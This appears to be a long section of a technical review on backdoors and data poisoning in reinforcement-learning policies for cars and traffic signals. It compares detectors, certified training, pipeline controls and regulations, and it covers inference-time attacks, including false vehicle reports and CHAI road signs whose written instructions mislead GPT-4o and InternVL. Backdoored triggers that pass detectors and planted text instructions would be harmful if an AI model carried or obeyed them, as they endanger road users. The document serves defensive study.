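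The guarantee also requires that clean observations extend only a limited distance in the discarded directions. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the same idea to radio networks, further assumes that triggered observations have a limited average size and that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the policy's output. In its tests, eight clean observations were enough for complete recovery. Eight observations can define at most eight directions, so such a small sample could suit a traffic signal with a few detectors but not a camera.

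Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested the projection on camera-like images from Breakout. It removed a trigger made of a white square in the corner of the screen, where clean images never vary in that way. It failed when the trigger was a missing brick in the wall at the top, even with 32,768 clean samples. Bricks disappear in every game, so this trigger lay within the safe subspace, although the game's rules made that particular gap practically impossible. The calculation also took several days, longer than training the policy.

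Researchers disagree about how much the projection harms normal performance. Yu and colleagues found that it more than halved the clean score in Breakout, from 445 to 212. Chen, Chin and colleagues measured a fall of only 6 per cent, from 22.9 to 21.5. The two teams scored the game differently and may also have kept different numbers of directions. In Chen, Chin and colleagues' table, the averages and standard deviations are identical with and without the trigger, for both the projection and BIRD, which would be surprising if the tests were separate.

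### Examining activity inside the network

Because the projection did not filter out the missing-brick trigger, Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of the trigger inside the policy's network. They assume the defender has the weights and an unmodified copy of the environment but lacks the resources to retrain the policy.

The defender runs the policy through 10,000 clean episodes, records the activity of 64 neurons, and finds the range that contains the middle 96 per cent of each neuron's values. About 4 per cent of clean readings fall outside their range, so a few such readings are weak evidence of a backdoor. The detector counts them and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold.

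The test used a small maze in which the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares, so it contained only objects that appear in normal mazes. The detector flagged 92 per cent of episodes with the trigger and 3 per cent of those without it.

Detection studies often summarise such results with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This curve plots the share of triggered cases a detector catches against the share of clean cases it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered case higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Vyas and colleagues report a best AUC of 0.96 in their introduction and 0.98 in their results.

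The result is encouraging because the trigger looked normal, but it comes from one maze and one kind of trigger. The tests did not include rare, harmless scenes, which might also produce unusual activity. The detector also evaluates whole episodes, so its alarm could come after a crash. A newer defence, *PolicyGuard* (2026), is designed to evaluate individual steps.

Another approach is to train a classifier on policies already labelled as clean or backdoored. Acharya and colleagues (2023) did this using how each policy's evaluation of its situation changed when the observation changed. Their classifier did well in TrojAI, a US government competition that supplied 300 policies for training and testing. Vyas and colleagues consider the approach impractical for driving because few users have the resources to train so many policies.

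### Monitoring the policy's choices

BehaviorGuard examines the probabilities that a policy assigns to its actions. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor shifts these probabilities slightly even when no trigger is present, because the same network has to produce both normal and backdoored behavior. The defender needs records of clean operation, but not the weights or the rewards.

From those records, the defender calculates the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. The drift score at each step is

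½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability that the policy now gives to action k. To judge a whole run, the program combines the average drift score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean operation. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than in 95 per cent of clean runs.

The score could miss a backdoor in a traffic signal controller. Suppose a clean policy switches the lights with certainty at one step in ten and otherwise keeps them as they are. The mean probability of switching is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so every switch scores 9 and every other step scores 0.11. An extra switch forced by a backdoor would also score 9, like a legitimate one. A backdoor that held one road at red would score 0.11 at every step, well below the clean average of 1, and so would look more normal than the clean policy. The means and standard deviations do not depend on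 the traffic, so the score doesn't reflect whether keeping the lights unchanged was sensible.

Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in games between robots, where backdoored policies had a narrower range of drift scores than clean ones. They added a measure of how abruptly the scores' frequency changes from step to step. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of clean episodes, the detector caught 88 to 92 per cent of triggered ones. Without the added measure, it caught only 45 to 52 per cent, although its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.84. A detector with a fairly high AUC can therefore perform poorly at a tolerable false-alarm rate. On four Atari games, the AUC was above 0.90.

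When five steps in a row exceed a drift threshold, BehaviorGuard starts replacing half of the policy's actions with actions typical of clean operation. The table shows how much performance each method restored, where 0 is the performance of the triggered policy without a defence and 1 is that of a clean policy.

| Type of attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoors | 0.883 | 1.074 | 1.054 |
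| False rewards kept within a limited range | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
| Trigger spread over four steps | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Trigger spread over the actions of several agents | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

The attack in the second row keeps false rewards within the normal range, as Rathbun and colleagues did. BIRD and SHINE rely on unusual rewards to recognise a trigger, so their results drop the most there. BehaviorGuard does not use rewards, but Yu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who keeps the drift small. They say it may need new clean records whenever the policy or its surroundings change.

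### Triggers that resemble normal traffic

Any method that looks for unusual inputs may miss a trigger as ordinary as the missing brick. The ring-road trigger also lay within the normal range, and two detection methods missed the false samples. A passing car on each side would look just as ordinary in camera images.

Methods that search for bad outcomes depend less on what the trigger looks like, but they have to separate harm caused by the backdoor from harm caused by the search itself. In a driving simulator, the searching opponent could be another car, which would soon learn to ram the car under test or brake in front of it, and these manoeuvres would make a clean policy crash too. The developer could repeat each manoeuvre with a simple car-following formula in place of the suspect policy. If the formula braked in time but the suspect policy accelerated, as the ring-road controller did,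 the policy would deserve closer examination.

### When the clean environment is missing

The table shows what each method requires. The tasks for BIRD and SHINE are those in the comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Chen, Chin and colleagues.

| Method | Policy weights | Clean data or environment | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | Only for repair | Not required | Competing robots |
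| Plan2Cleanse | Not required | Not required | Competing robots, mobile network, Atari |
| BIRD | Required | Required | Competing robots, team games, Atari |
| SHINE | Required | Not required | Competing robots, team games, Atari |
| Projection | Not required | Required | Atari, radio network |
| Activity inside the network | Required | Required | Maze |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities only | Required | Competing robots, team games, Atari |

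None of these tasks involves transport. The closest evidence from driving is that the two methods failed on the ring road and that smoothing and DP-SGD, which act during training, had mixed results in MetaDrive.

A developer whose only simulator came from a dishonest supplier may have no clean environment. In the Daze attack, the simulator adds the trigger to about 1 per cent of steps. If the developer recorded "clean" behaviour in that simulator, the records would contain the trigger too.

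How much this matters depends on the method. BehaviorGuard's threshold for a single step is the 95th percentile of clean scores. If 1 per cent of the recorded steps had triggers and very high scores, the threshold would rise only to about the 96th percentile of the clean scores, and triggered steps would still exceed it. The attacker would have to put triggers in at least 5 per cent of the recorded steps to raise the threshold to the level of the triggered scores.

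The projection is more fragile. In the example with two detectors, clean data do not vary perpendicular to the diagonal. If the trigger changed (7, 7) to (11, 3) in 1 per cent of the records, the variance in that direction would rise from zero to about 0.32, and a developer who kept every direction with noticeable variation would keep the trigger.

The search methods do not need clean data, but they depend on the simulator to show the consequences of an action. A Daze simulator never carries out the target action at the trigger, so a search might produce the trigger and get a response from the policy, yet record no crash and little loss of reward.

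A developer could avoid these problems by testing the policy in a second simulator from an unrelated supplier, or by collecting clean observations from real vehicles or detectors. Collecting real observations would be easiest for a traffic signal, because a city could record traffic counts at the crossing. These recordings would not show how traffic responds to the policy's actions, so they would help more with the projection than with a search for triggers.

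### False alarms

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To keep false alarms to one per 1,000 hours of driving, the detector can wrongly flag only about one decision in 36 million.

The published rates often refer to whole episodes. If an episode were a half-hour trip, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would mean one false alarm every 50 hours on average. That might be acceptable for a single car, but a fleet making 20,000 trips a day would have about 200 false alarms daily.

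Most alarms would be false even with a good detector, because triggers are rare. Suppose one trip in 10,000 contained a trigger and a detector had the maze test's rates of 92 per cent detection and 3 per cent false positives. About one alarm in 327 would be genuine. After 300 false alarms, operators might well ignore the next one.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if they were independent, because an unusual traffic scene usually lasts for several seconds. BehaviorGuard's threshold flags 5 per cent of clean steps. At ten decisions a second, independent false alarms would produce five in a row about once in 89 hours (a probability of 0.05⁵ at each step). If each false alarm had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, five in a row would occur at about 2 per cent of steps, or 737 times an hour.

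Waiting for five decisions takes half a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels seven metres. In the ring-road attack, the car crashed about a second after the trigger.

### Responding to an alarm

Vyas and colleagues suggest that a car could hand control to a human operator. This is reasonable if alarms are rare and the person is already paying attention. A robotaxi has no driver, and a remote operator would need time to understand the scene, so the car would still have to drive itself safely for several seconds.

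BehaviorGuard's replacement actions would be unsafe for this purpose because they depend only on how many steps have passed since the start of the run. A car 40 seconds into a trip would do whatever clean cars had most often done 40 seconds into theirs, regardless of what was in front of it. This may work in Atari games because they begin in much the same way each time.

Plan2Cleanse makes a new plan from the current state, which is closer to what a car needs. When the opponent does something that resembles a known trigger, it simulates alternatives to the policy's action and chooses the one with the highest return. In the race between humanoids, this raised the backdoored robot's win rate from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent, above the 47.0 per cent of a clean policy. With four-legged robots, the win rate reached 31.3 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for PolicyCleanse.

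The planner could be too slow for a car. Each new plan for the robots required 2,000 simulated steps. In the mobile network, 50 steps took 26 milliseconds. At that speed, 2,000 steps would take about a second, ten times as long as a car has between decisions. DriveRL already simulates up to 320 steps per decision, so a smaller search might be feasible. The planner would also need an accurate simulator that the attacker had not tampered with, and it responds only to triggers that the earlier search has found.

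A safer response might depend on how strong the evidence is. After a single alarm, the car could save the observation for later analysis and leave more room ahead. After repeated alarms, a separate controller could slow the car and stop it away from traffic. This controller should come from a different training pipeline or follow fixed rules, because a second policy trained on the same data might contain the same backdoor.

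Stopping has risks of its own. A stationary car in a live lane can cause a crash, and an attacker who learned what sets off the detector could stop even cars whose policies contain no backdoor. A traffic signal has the simpler option of returning to a fixed timetable, which would lengthen some queues but keep the crossing working while engineers examined the policy.

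## Limiting poisoning through certified training and pipeline security

A developer can train a policy so that a few false records have little influence on it, instead of looking for a backdoor afterwards. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that limits how far the policy's actions or return can change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training records, whatever the trigger looks like.

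*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes certified guarantees against attacks on training as under-explored compared with the mature field of guarantees against inference-time attacks. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the most popular approach is a vote among separately trained models, and another relies on differential privacy. Researchers have applied both to offline reinforcement learning.

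### Splitting the data and voting

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, used voting:

1. A fixed rule assigns each recorded trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups.
2. The developer trains a separate policy on each group.
3. In operation, all 50 policies receive the current state and vote, and the vehicle takes the action with the most votes.

The rule must depend only on the trajectory itself. COPA adds up the numbers that describe the trajectory's states and uses the remainder after division by 50. If the developer dealt out trajectories in order, like cards, removing one would shift all the later ones into different groups and could change every policy. With COPA's rule, a trajectory that an attacker adds goes into one group, and the other 49 policies train on the same data as before. (The guarantee also assumes that the same data always produce the same policy, so the developer has to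 fix the random choices in training.)

Suppose 33 policies vote to brake and 17 to continue. Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead by two, because braking loses a vote and continuing gains one. After seven switches the vote is 26 to 24, and the car still brakes. After eight it is a tie. In general, the number of changes that cannot alter the action is

K = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

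where n₁ is the number of votes for the winning action and n₂ the number for its closest rival. The term t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In this example K is 7, or 8 if braking wins ties.

The limit of seven refers to trajectories added or removed. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one group and the substitute may land in another. The vote is therefore safe against only three arbitrary replacements. An attacker who falsifies only rewards or actions has less influence, because COPA assigns trajectories to groups using only their states. The altered trajectory stays in its group and can change only one vote.

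The guarantee is that the action stays the same, whether or not it is the right one. It also holds when trajectories are removed from the dataset, which is useful because a developer rarely knows whether the data are clean. If the trained policies vote 33 to 17 to brake, they would still have chosen to brake if any seven trajectories had been left out.

But a large certificate is not evidence that the data are clean. Suppose an attacker has supplied a tenth of all the drives, as in the MetaDrive experiments. About a tenth of every group is then poisoned, and all 50 policies may learn the backdoor. If they did, they would all vote for the target action when the trigger appeared, and the formula would give a K of 24 or 25, the highest possible.

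### Voting in a driving simulator

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games and on Highway, a simple driving simulation with episodes of 30 steps. In Highway, the average K was between 6.5 and 8.0 with 50 policies, depending on the learning algorithm, and between 4.2 and 5.0 with 30. Voting did not worsen normal driving. Fifty voting policies earned an average total reward of 29.05, compared with 28.90 for one policy trained on all the data. In Breakout, one of the Atari games, voting reduced the average score from 97.6 to 60.3, although the single policy's scores varied very widely.

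An average can hide individual steps where the vote is close. These are often the difficult decisions, and a few poisoned trajectories may be enough to change them. To make such decisions harder to change, Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes from the preceding steps. In their example, six policies split three to three at the current step, so a single changed vote could decide the action. Over the last seven steps, the original action leads by 36 votes to 6. Corrupting one policy can reduce that lead of 30 by at most 14, so the original action would still lead by at least 2 if two policies were corrupted.

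Counting votes over several steps works only if the right action tends to stay the same from one step to the next. In Highway, the 50 policies changed their joint action at more than half of all steps, and counting votes over four steps cut the average reward from 29.05 to 13.43. When a car suddenly has to brake, votes from earlier steps can delay its response.

COPA can also certify a minimum total reward. It follows every sequence of actions that an attacker with K changes could cause and finds the lowest total reward. This requires a simulator in which the same action always has the same result, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Wu and colleagues could cover all 30 steps in Highway but limited the search to 75 steps in Breakout.

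The number of policies limits all of these guarantees. Switching half the votes removes any lead, so a guarantee based on 50 policies can never cover more than 25 changed trajectories. That is 0.02 per cent of the 121,892 trajectories in the dataset for the game Freeway, and 0.01 per cent of the 209,049 for Breakout. To guarantee against changes to a share p of any dataset, a developer would have to divide it so that each policy trained on at most 1/(2p) trajectories. For 1 per cent this is 50 trajectories, and for 10 per cent it is five, which is too few to train a policy to drive.

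### Limiting each record's influence with noise

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses differential privacy, a technique originally designed to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. Differential privacy adds enough randomness to a calculation that the result is almost equally likely with or without any one record, so a false record also has little influence.

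The program trains on random samples of the data and, like the DP-SGD defence tested in MetaDrive, limits the size of each update and adds noise to it. To protect against false trajectories, it limits the contribution of each whole trajectory in the same way. For any set S of possible results, the training then satisfies

P(S with poisoned data) ≤ e^ε × P(S with clean data) + δ.

A small ε means that poisoning can change the probabilities only slightly, and δ allows for rare exceptions. The value of ε rises with the number of records the attacker may change. If the total reward always lies between 0 and b, it follows that

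average poisoned reward ≥ e^(−ε) × (average clean reward − bδ).

Suppose the clean policy averages 80 out of 100 and δ is 0.001. If ε is 0.5 for a certain number of false records, the poisoned policy must still average at least 48.5. If ε is 1, the guarantee falls to 29.4. The paper's best results use a variant, Rényi differential privacy, that bounds the combined effect of many noisy updates more tightly.

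The defence is "multi-level" because it covers changes to single steps or to whole trajectories, and certifies either the average return or the action in a particular state. To certify actions, Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies with different random noise and counted their votes. A false trajectory may reach all of these policies, whereas in COPA it reaches only one. The researchers used the votes to estimate how likely noisy training is to produce each action, and required 99.9 per cent confidence in these estimates. The 33–17 vote would be too close to certify anything, because the true probability of braking could be as low as about 42 per cent.

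The table shows their results for one learning algorithm, DQN, at the noise level that made normal scores most comparable with COPA's. The last two columns give the number of false trajectories that could not change the action.

| Game | Training | Normal score | Average certified | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No added noise | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
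| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout | No added noise | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

Liu and colleagues describe the certified amounts of poisoning as about five times larger than before. The highest values did increase that much, but the average in Breakout barely improved. More noise raised that average to 16.9 trajectories but cut the normal score to 268.4.

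In their best-known results, they certified that the average return in Freeway would fall by less than half with 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. In Breakout, the figures were 2.05 and 0.0075 per cent. These percentages appear to refer to datasets of very different sizes. The new Freeway dataset had 976 trajectories, so 7.17 per cent is about 70. If COPA's figure refers to the original dataset of 121,892 trajectories, then 0.008 per cent is about 10. The number of poisoned trajectories tolerated would then be about seven times higher in Freeway, although the percentages differ about nine-hundredfold, and about five times higher in Breakout. This is still a real advance, especially as the new guarantee covers random environments and full-length episodes.

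Certificates are based on the worst possible attack, so real attacks may do less damage. Liu and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward in 10 per cent of the trajectories for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The average return fell from 87.0 to 68.5, well above the certified minimum of 48.8. With 20 per cent of trajectories poisoned, the return was 61.0 and the certified minimum was 23.2. Both attacks were crude, however, and neither was a backdoor.

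*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports similar evidence from language models. With 10 per cent of the training preferences poisoned, a vote among 20 models reduced one attack's success rate from 35.7 to 1.5 per cent. In a dataset of realistic size, 20 votes could not certify robustness to nearly that much poisoning. Voting may therefore be worthwhile even against more poisoning than its guarantee covers, but nobody has shown this for the traffic backdoors.

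Neither COPA nor the differential-privacy method can certify a continuous action such as a steering angle. COPA takes a vote over a short list of possible actions, and the differential-privacy guarantee on actions also requires such a list. The differential-privacy guarantee on return covers continuous actions, but the published values are for clean environments, where a backdoor is designed to do no harm.

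### Certified amounts and real poisoning rates

Attack studies usually report the share of steps altered, while certificates cover a fixed number of changes. The table converts the rates from several attacks into the number of altered steps in a dataset of 2 million steps, the size Liu and colleagues used for each game.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Altered steps in 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 0.003% | 60 |
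| TrojDRL | 0.025% | 500 |
| SleeperNets, Highway Merge | up to 0.5% | up to 10,000 |
| Two passing cars, MetaDrive | 10% | 200,000 |

The average certificate for changes to single steps was 145.5 in Freeway and 7.9 in Breakout, at the noise levels in the previous table. Only BadRL's amount of poisoning is within the Freeway certificate, and no attack's amount is within the Breakout certificate. The first three attacks interfered with online training, so they might need a higher poisoning rate to work on a fixed dataset of this size.

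How the attacker distributes the changes also matters. A trajectory in this Freeway dataset has about 2,050 steps. One false step in every 4,000 would therefore affect about half of all trajectories, far more than COPA can certify. If the attacker put the same 500 false steps into a single trajectory, they would count as at most two changes under COPA.

DP-SGD's failure against the MetaDrive backdoors is consistent with Liu and colleagues' guarantee, which weakens as the attacker's share of the data grows.

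### Why these certificates do not cover a hostile simulator

Both certificates compare training on a clean dataset with training on a slightly altered one. A policy that learns online in a dishonest supplier's simulator has no clean dataset for comparison, because the simulator produces every trajectory. The simulator also responds to the policy's actions, so in the Daze attack it can punish the policy for ignoring the trigger throughout training.

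Splitting the simulator's output into 50 groups would not help either, because all the groups would come from the same source and every policy could learn the same backdoor. Wu and colleagues warn against trusting their guarantee if an attacker can change many trajectories or modify the training algorithm. Tampering with the rollout buffer would be such a case, because it alters the data after the developer has divided them.

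A developer could apply the voting idea to suppliers instead. If three policies from unrelated simulators all voted to brake, one dishonest supplier could not change the result, but it could change the result of a two-to-one vote. None of the studies described here tested this arrangement, and three simulators would be expensive to maintain.

### Controls on the training pipeline

Other controls restrict who can change the pipeline, or make changes easier to find. The evidence for them is weaker than for the two certified methods, which researchers have tested, although only in games, Highway and a simulated robot. The controls in the next table are recommendations or follow from how the attacks work, and none of the studies described here measured how well they stop poisoning.

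| Control | Access point it closes | Access point it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and provenance records | Data or weights changed after signing | Data or weights already false when signed |
| Separate control of reward code | Rewards changed by one insider or by the simulator | False states, actions or dynamics |
| Review of simulator source | Hidden code that the reviewers can read | Compiled parts, learned models and plausible wrong settings |
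| Retraining in an independent simulator | Behaviour that only the first simulator taught | Data, reward code or model parts common to both |

A digital signature lets a developer check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The vehicle should check the signature on its weights file each time it loads the file, because a check at download would miss a later substitution. This would stop someone from replacing DriveRL's policy file with an edited one, unless they could also use the signing key. Signatures don't protect against a dishonest supplier, who can sign a poisoned policy.

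A provenance record lists where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards. For a recorded drive, it might name the vehicle, the software version, the annotation company and every later edit. If the annotation company turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use the records to find everything it handled, remove it and retrain. The record does not, however, show that the drive is genuine. In a survey covering the security of world models, Liu and colleagues also recommend provenance records for maps, logs and feedback from operation. For scenes from a learned simulator, the record should also name the version of the model that generated them.

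Under separate control of the reward code, whoever runs the training cannot change the reward alone, and the reward is calculated on a machine the simulator supplier cannot reach. A reviewer could also use an independent log to recalculate a random sample of rewards. If one reward in 4,000 were false, as in TrojDRL, checking 12,000 steps would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At BadRL's rate, the reviewer would need to check about 100,000 steps for the same chance, still a tiny part of a training run like DriveRL's.

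The log must come from a part of the pipeline that the attacker does not control. In a system like CLEAR, a compromised simulator machine could send false states that match the false rewards. This control would also not protect against a partner agent that loses on purpose, because the rewards in that attack are correct.

Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators. A reviewer could search the code of such a simulator for an attack like Daze by looking for any place where it carries out a different action from the one it received. Domain randomisation complicates this search because it may disturb actions for legitimate reasons. The reviewer must also confirm that the program in use comes from the reviewed code and repeat the check after each update.

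A developer can check a simulator for tampering by replaying its recorded steps in a second, independently built simulator and comparing the outcomes. In the Daze attack, a learner that takes the target action at the trigger gets the same state back, so a car travelling at 14 metres per second would stand still for one step. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the second simulator would move the car 1.4 metres. Untampered simulators also differ slightly in how they model friction or braking, so the comparison would work best for large discrepancies like this one.

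Retraining from random weights in the second simulator is a stronger measure than testing the existing policy there. The new policy would not inherit the old backdoor, whereas an ordinary test would probably never present the trigger. Fine-tuning the existing policy gives less assurance because part of the backdoor may survive. The two simulators also need to be independent, since retraining can reintroduce the backdoor if both replay the same poisoned recordings or if both policies start from the same supplied vision model.

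### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The article doesn't mention simulators, though a simulator's output could count as training data. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outside hacker better than an employee or supplier with legitimate access.

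Article 15 does not apply directly to most vehicles. The Act exempts products covered by certain sectoral laws, including the EU's vehicle type-approval rules, from most of its requirements. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The same applies to railways, marine equipment and civil aviation.

A traffic signal may fall under the Act itself, because the list of high-risk uses includes safety components used to manage road traffic. One could dispute whether a learned controller is a safety component if it only times the green lights and separate hardware prevents conflicting greens.

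The duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

UN Regulation 155 applies to new vehicles in the EU and several other markets. To obtain approval, a manufacturer must have a system for managing cybersecurity risks during development, production and use, including risks from suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes software tampered with before an otherwise valid update, which would cover a poisoned weight file. The regulation does not mention training data or simulators, so they come within its scope only if the manufacturer or the approval authority recognises them as a risk to the vehicle.

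ISO/SAE 21434, which many manufacturers use to meet Regulation 155, also has no special rules for machine learning. It sets out how to analyse threats and divide responsibilities with suppliers, and it requires companies to manage tools that can affect a product's cybersecurity. A training simulator is such a tool, but a company could easily overlook it because the standard was written with more conventional development tools in mind.

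ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, applies more directly to the training process. It covers dataset quality and confidence in the tools used to develop AI. However, it mainly addresses accidental error and poor performance, and a simulator could pass accuracy checks while containing a deliberate trigger. Like ISO/SAE 21434, it is not law in itself.

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, the most detailed official advice on poisoned data. Its voluntary recommendations are to track where data come from, keep signed records that nobody can alter unnoticed, verify files with cryptographic checksums and use digital signatures for later revisions. The advice covers recorded drives and traffic counts well but gives no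 specific instructions for simulators. A signature on simulated data would confirm only which simulator produced them.

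## How training-time attacks compare with attacks on systems in operation

Signatures, reviewed simulators and certified training offer no protection against an attacker who acts only once the policy is in use. Such an attacker can falsify sensor readings, send false messages, put up a misleading object, or drive in a way that the policy handles badly. Four of the six driving attacks that Demontis and colleagues reviewed are of this kind.

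### Changing the input instead of the policy

Let π be a clean policy, π⁺ a poisoned one and o the observation. The action a then comes about in one of three ways:

- Inference-time attack: a = π(o + c), where c is a change of limited size
- Poisoned policy without a trigger: a = π⁺(o)
- Backdoor: a = π⁺(δ(o)), where δ(o) is the observation with the trigger added

An inference-time attacker looks for the change to the input that makes a clean policy earn the lowest return or take an action the attacker has chosen. Suppose a signal adds 0.5 for each car on the side road, subtracts 0.3 for each car on the main road, and gives the side road a green light if the total is above zero. With 6 cars on the side road and 11 on the main road, the total is −0.3 and the main road keeps its green. If the attacker adds one fake car to the side road, the total rises to 0.2 and the side road gets the green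 instead.

A camera gives the attacker thousands of inputs to alter. If each of 10,000 pixels has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, raising or lowering every pixel by 0.01 to match the sign of its weight increases the weighted sum by 1, though the image looks the same to a person. An attacker who has the policy's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel. An attacker without them can train a copy from the policy's observed behaviour and find a change that fools the copy, which may also work on the original.

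Two of the four driving attacks used patterns painted on the road, and the other two changed the observations directly. None of the researchers tested a real vehicle. Demontis and colleagues also found it unclear whether an attacker could calculate the changes fast enough to affect a moving car, or whether changes found on one model would work on another. A single change calculated in advance for many situations would remove the need to calculate quickly.

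Another road user can attack a driving policy without falsifying anything. Training an opponent against a clean policy, as PolicyCleanse does against a suspect one, finds the clean policy's ordinary weaknesses. For instance, someone who knows that a robotaxi always yields could hold it in place by repeatedly stepping in front of it. Demontis and colleagues considered it an open question how well a hostile agent in traffic could exploit a driving policy.

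### False reports to traffic signals

Connected vehicles could one day report their presence to traffic signals by radio. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulates what would happen if some of them sent false reports. The simulated network, based on Monaco, had 493 vehicles and 30 signalled junctions, and the signal controllers had already been trained by reinforcement learning. Thirty randomly chosen vehicles could each report itself as up to ten vehicles. These vehicles had no access to the signals' policies, so they also used reinforcement learning to learn when to send false reports, and they exchanged information when they approached the same junction.

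| Reports from the 30 vehicles | Their average wait | Other vehicles' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15.33 s | 25.31 s |
| Always claim to be ten vehicles | 1.95 s | 37.59 s |
| Learned false reports | 1.15 s | 40.93 s |

The learned reports cut the colluders' waiting time by 92.5 per cent, but colluders who always claimed to be ten vehicles cut it by 87 per cent without any learning. Other vehicles waited about 62 per cent longer, though this varied widely between the five random groups of colluders. In total, the 30 colluders waited about 425 seconds less, and the other 463 vehicles waited about 7,200 seconds more. Each colluder saved less time when more vehicles joined the scheme.

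Qu and colleagues recommend strict certification of vehicles and frequent updates to the signals' policies. They estimate that 1,000 practice episodes could take at least a year on real roads, so updates might make the colluders' knowledge out of date before they could use it. Updates would probably do little against a vehicle that simply claims to be ten vehicles, and frequent retraining would give someone with access to the training more chances to poison it.

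The attack by Saleh and colleagues needs only one sender. It targeted a PPO controller at a simulated junction in Cologne, which chose one of eight signal phases every ten seconds from reported queues and waiting times. The attacker could add invented vehicles to the two lanes of one approach but could not change the other reports. The attacker trained a copy of the controller by watching that approach and the signal. The copy predicted 79 per cent of the controller's choices, and the attacker used it to select false counts. The table compares the average wait across the network under this method and two simpler ones.

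| False reports | Up to 10 invented vehicles per lane | Up to 20 invented vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random numbers | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Numbers chosen with the copy | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

Always reporting the maximum did at least as much damage as using the copy. Access to the controller's weights hardly helped either when the attacker could only add vehicles to one approach. An attacker who could raise or lower every input increased the average wait to 56.4 seconds, but no roadside sender could do that.

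With ten invented vehicles per lane, the attacker's approach received 66 per cent of the green time, up from 46 per cent. The average wait there fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The controller was working normally on false information, so retraining it on clean data would not necessarily help. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether reported queues are consistent and grow at a physically possible rate.

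A fixed timetable produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction, longer than under any of the attacks in the table. A city that switched to that timetable in response to an alarm would have made the delays worse, although a better timetable might not have.

The result also depends on how a city collects reports. An attacker using one car might need several false identities to invent 20 vehicles in a lane, unless the attacker controlled a device that reported for the whole approach. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the ten-vehicle attack on five separately trained controllers, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the controller in the table was more vulnerable than most.

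### Signs that a vehicle reads as instructions

Some experimental vehicles use a general vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to decide what to do. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that a sign bearing a written instruction can mislead such a model. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, which are off-the-shelf models, not policies trained to drive by reinforcement learning.

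The attacker first asks another language model for short phrases and tests them on the target, using the failures to get better suggestions. A search program then finds the phrase and colours that work on the most images. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights, but must be able to query the target and know its operator's instructions. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images the search had not used.

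| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time when no sign was present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The paper's headline success rate for the police-car task, 95.5 per cent, is also higher than the rates in its main results, which are 92.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 92.5 per cent for InternVL.

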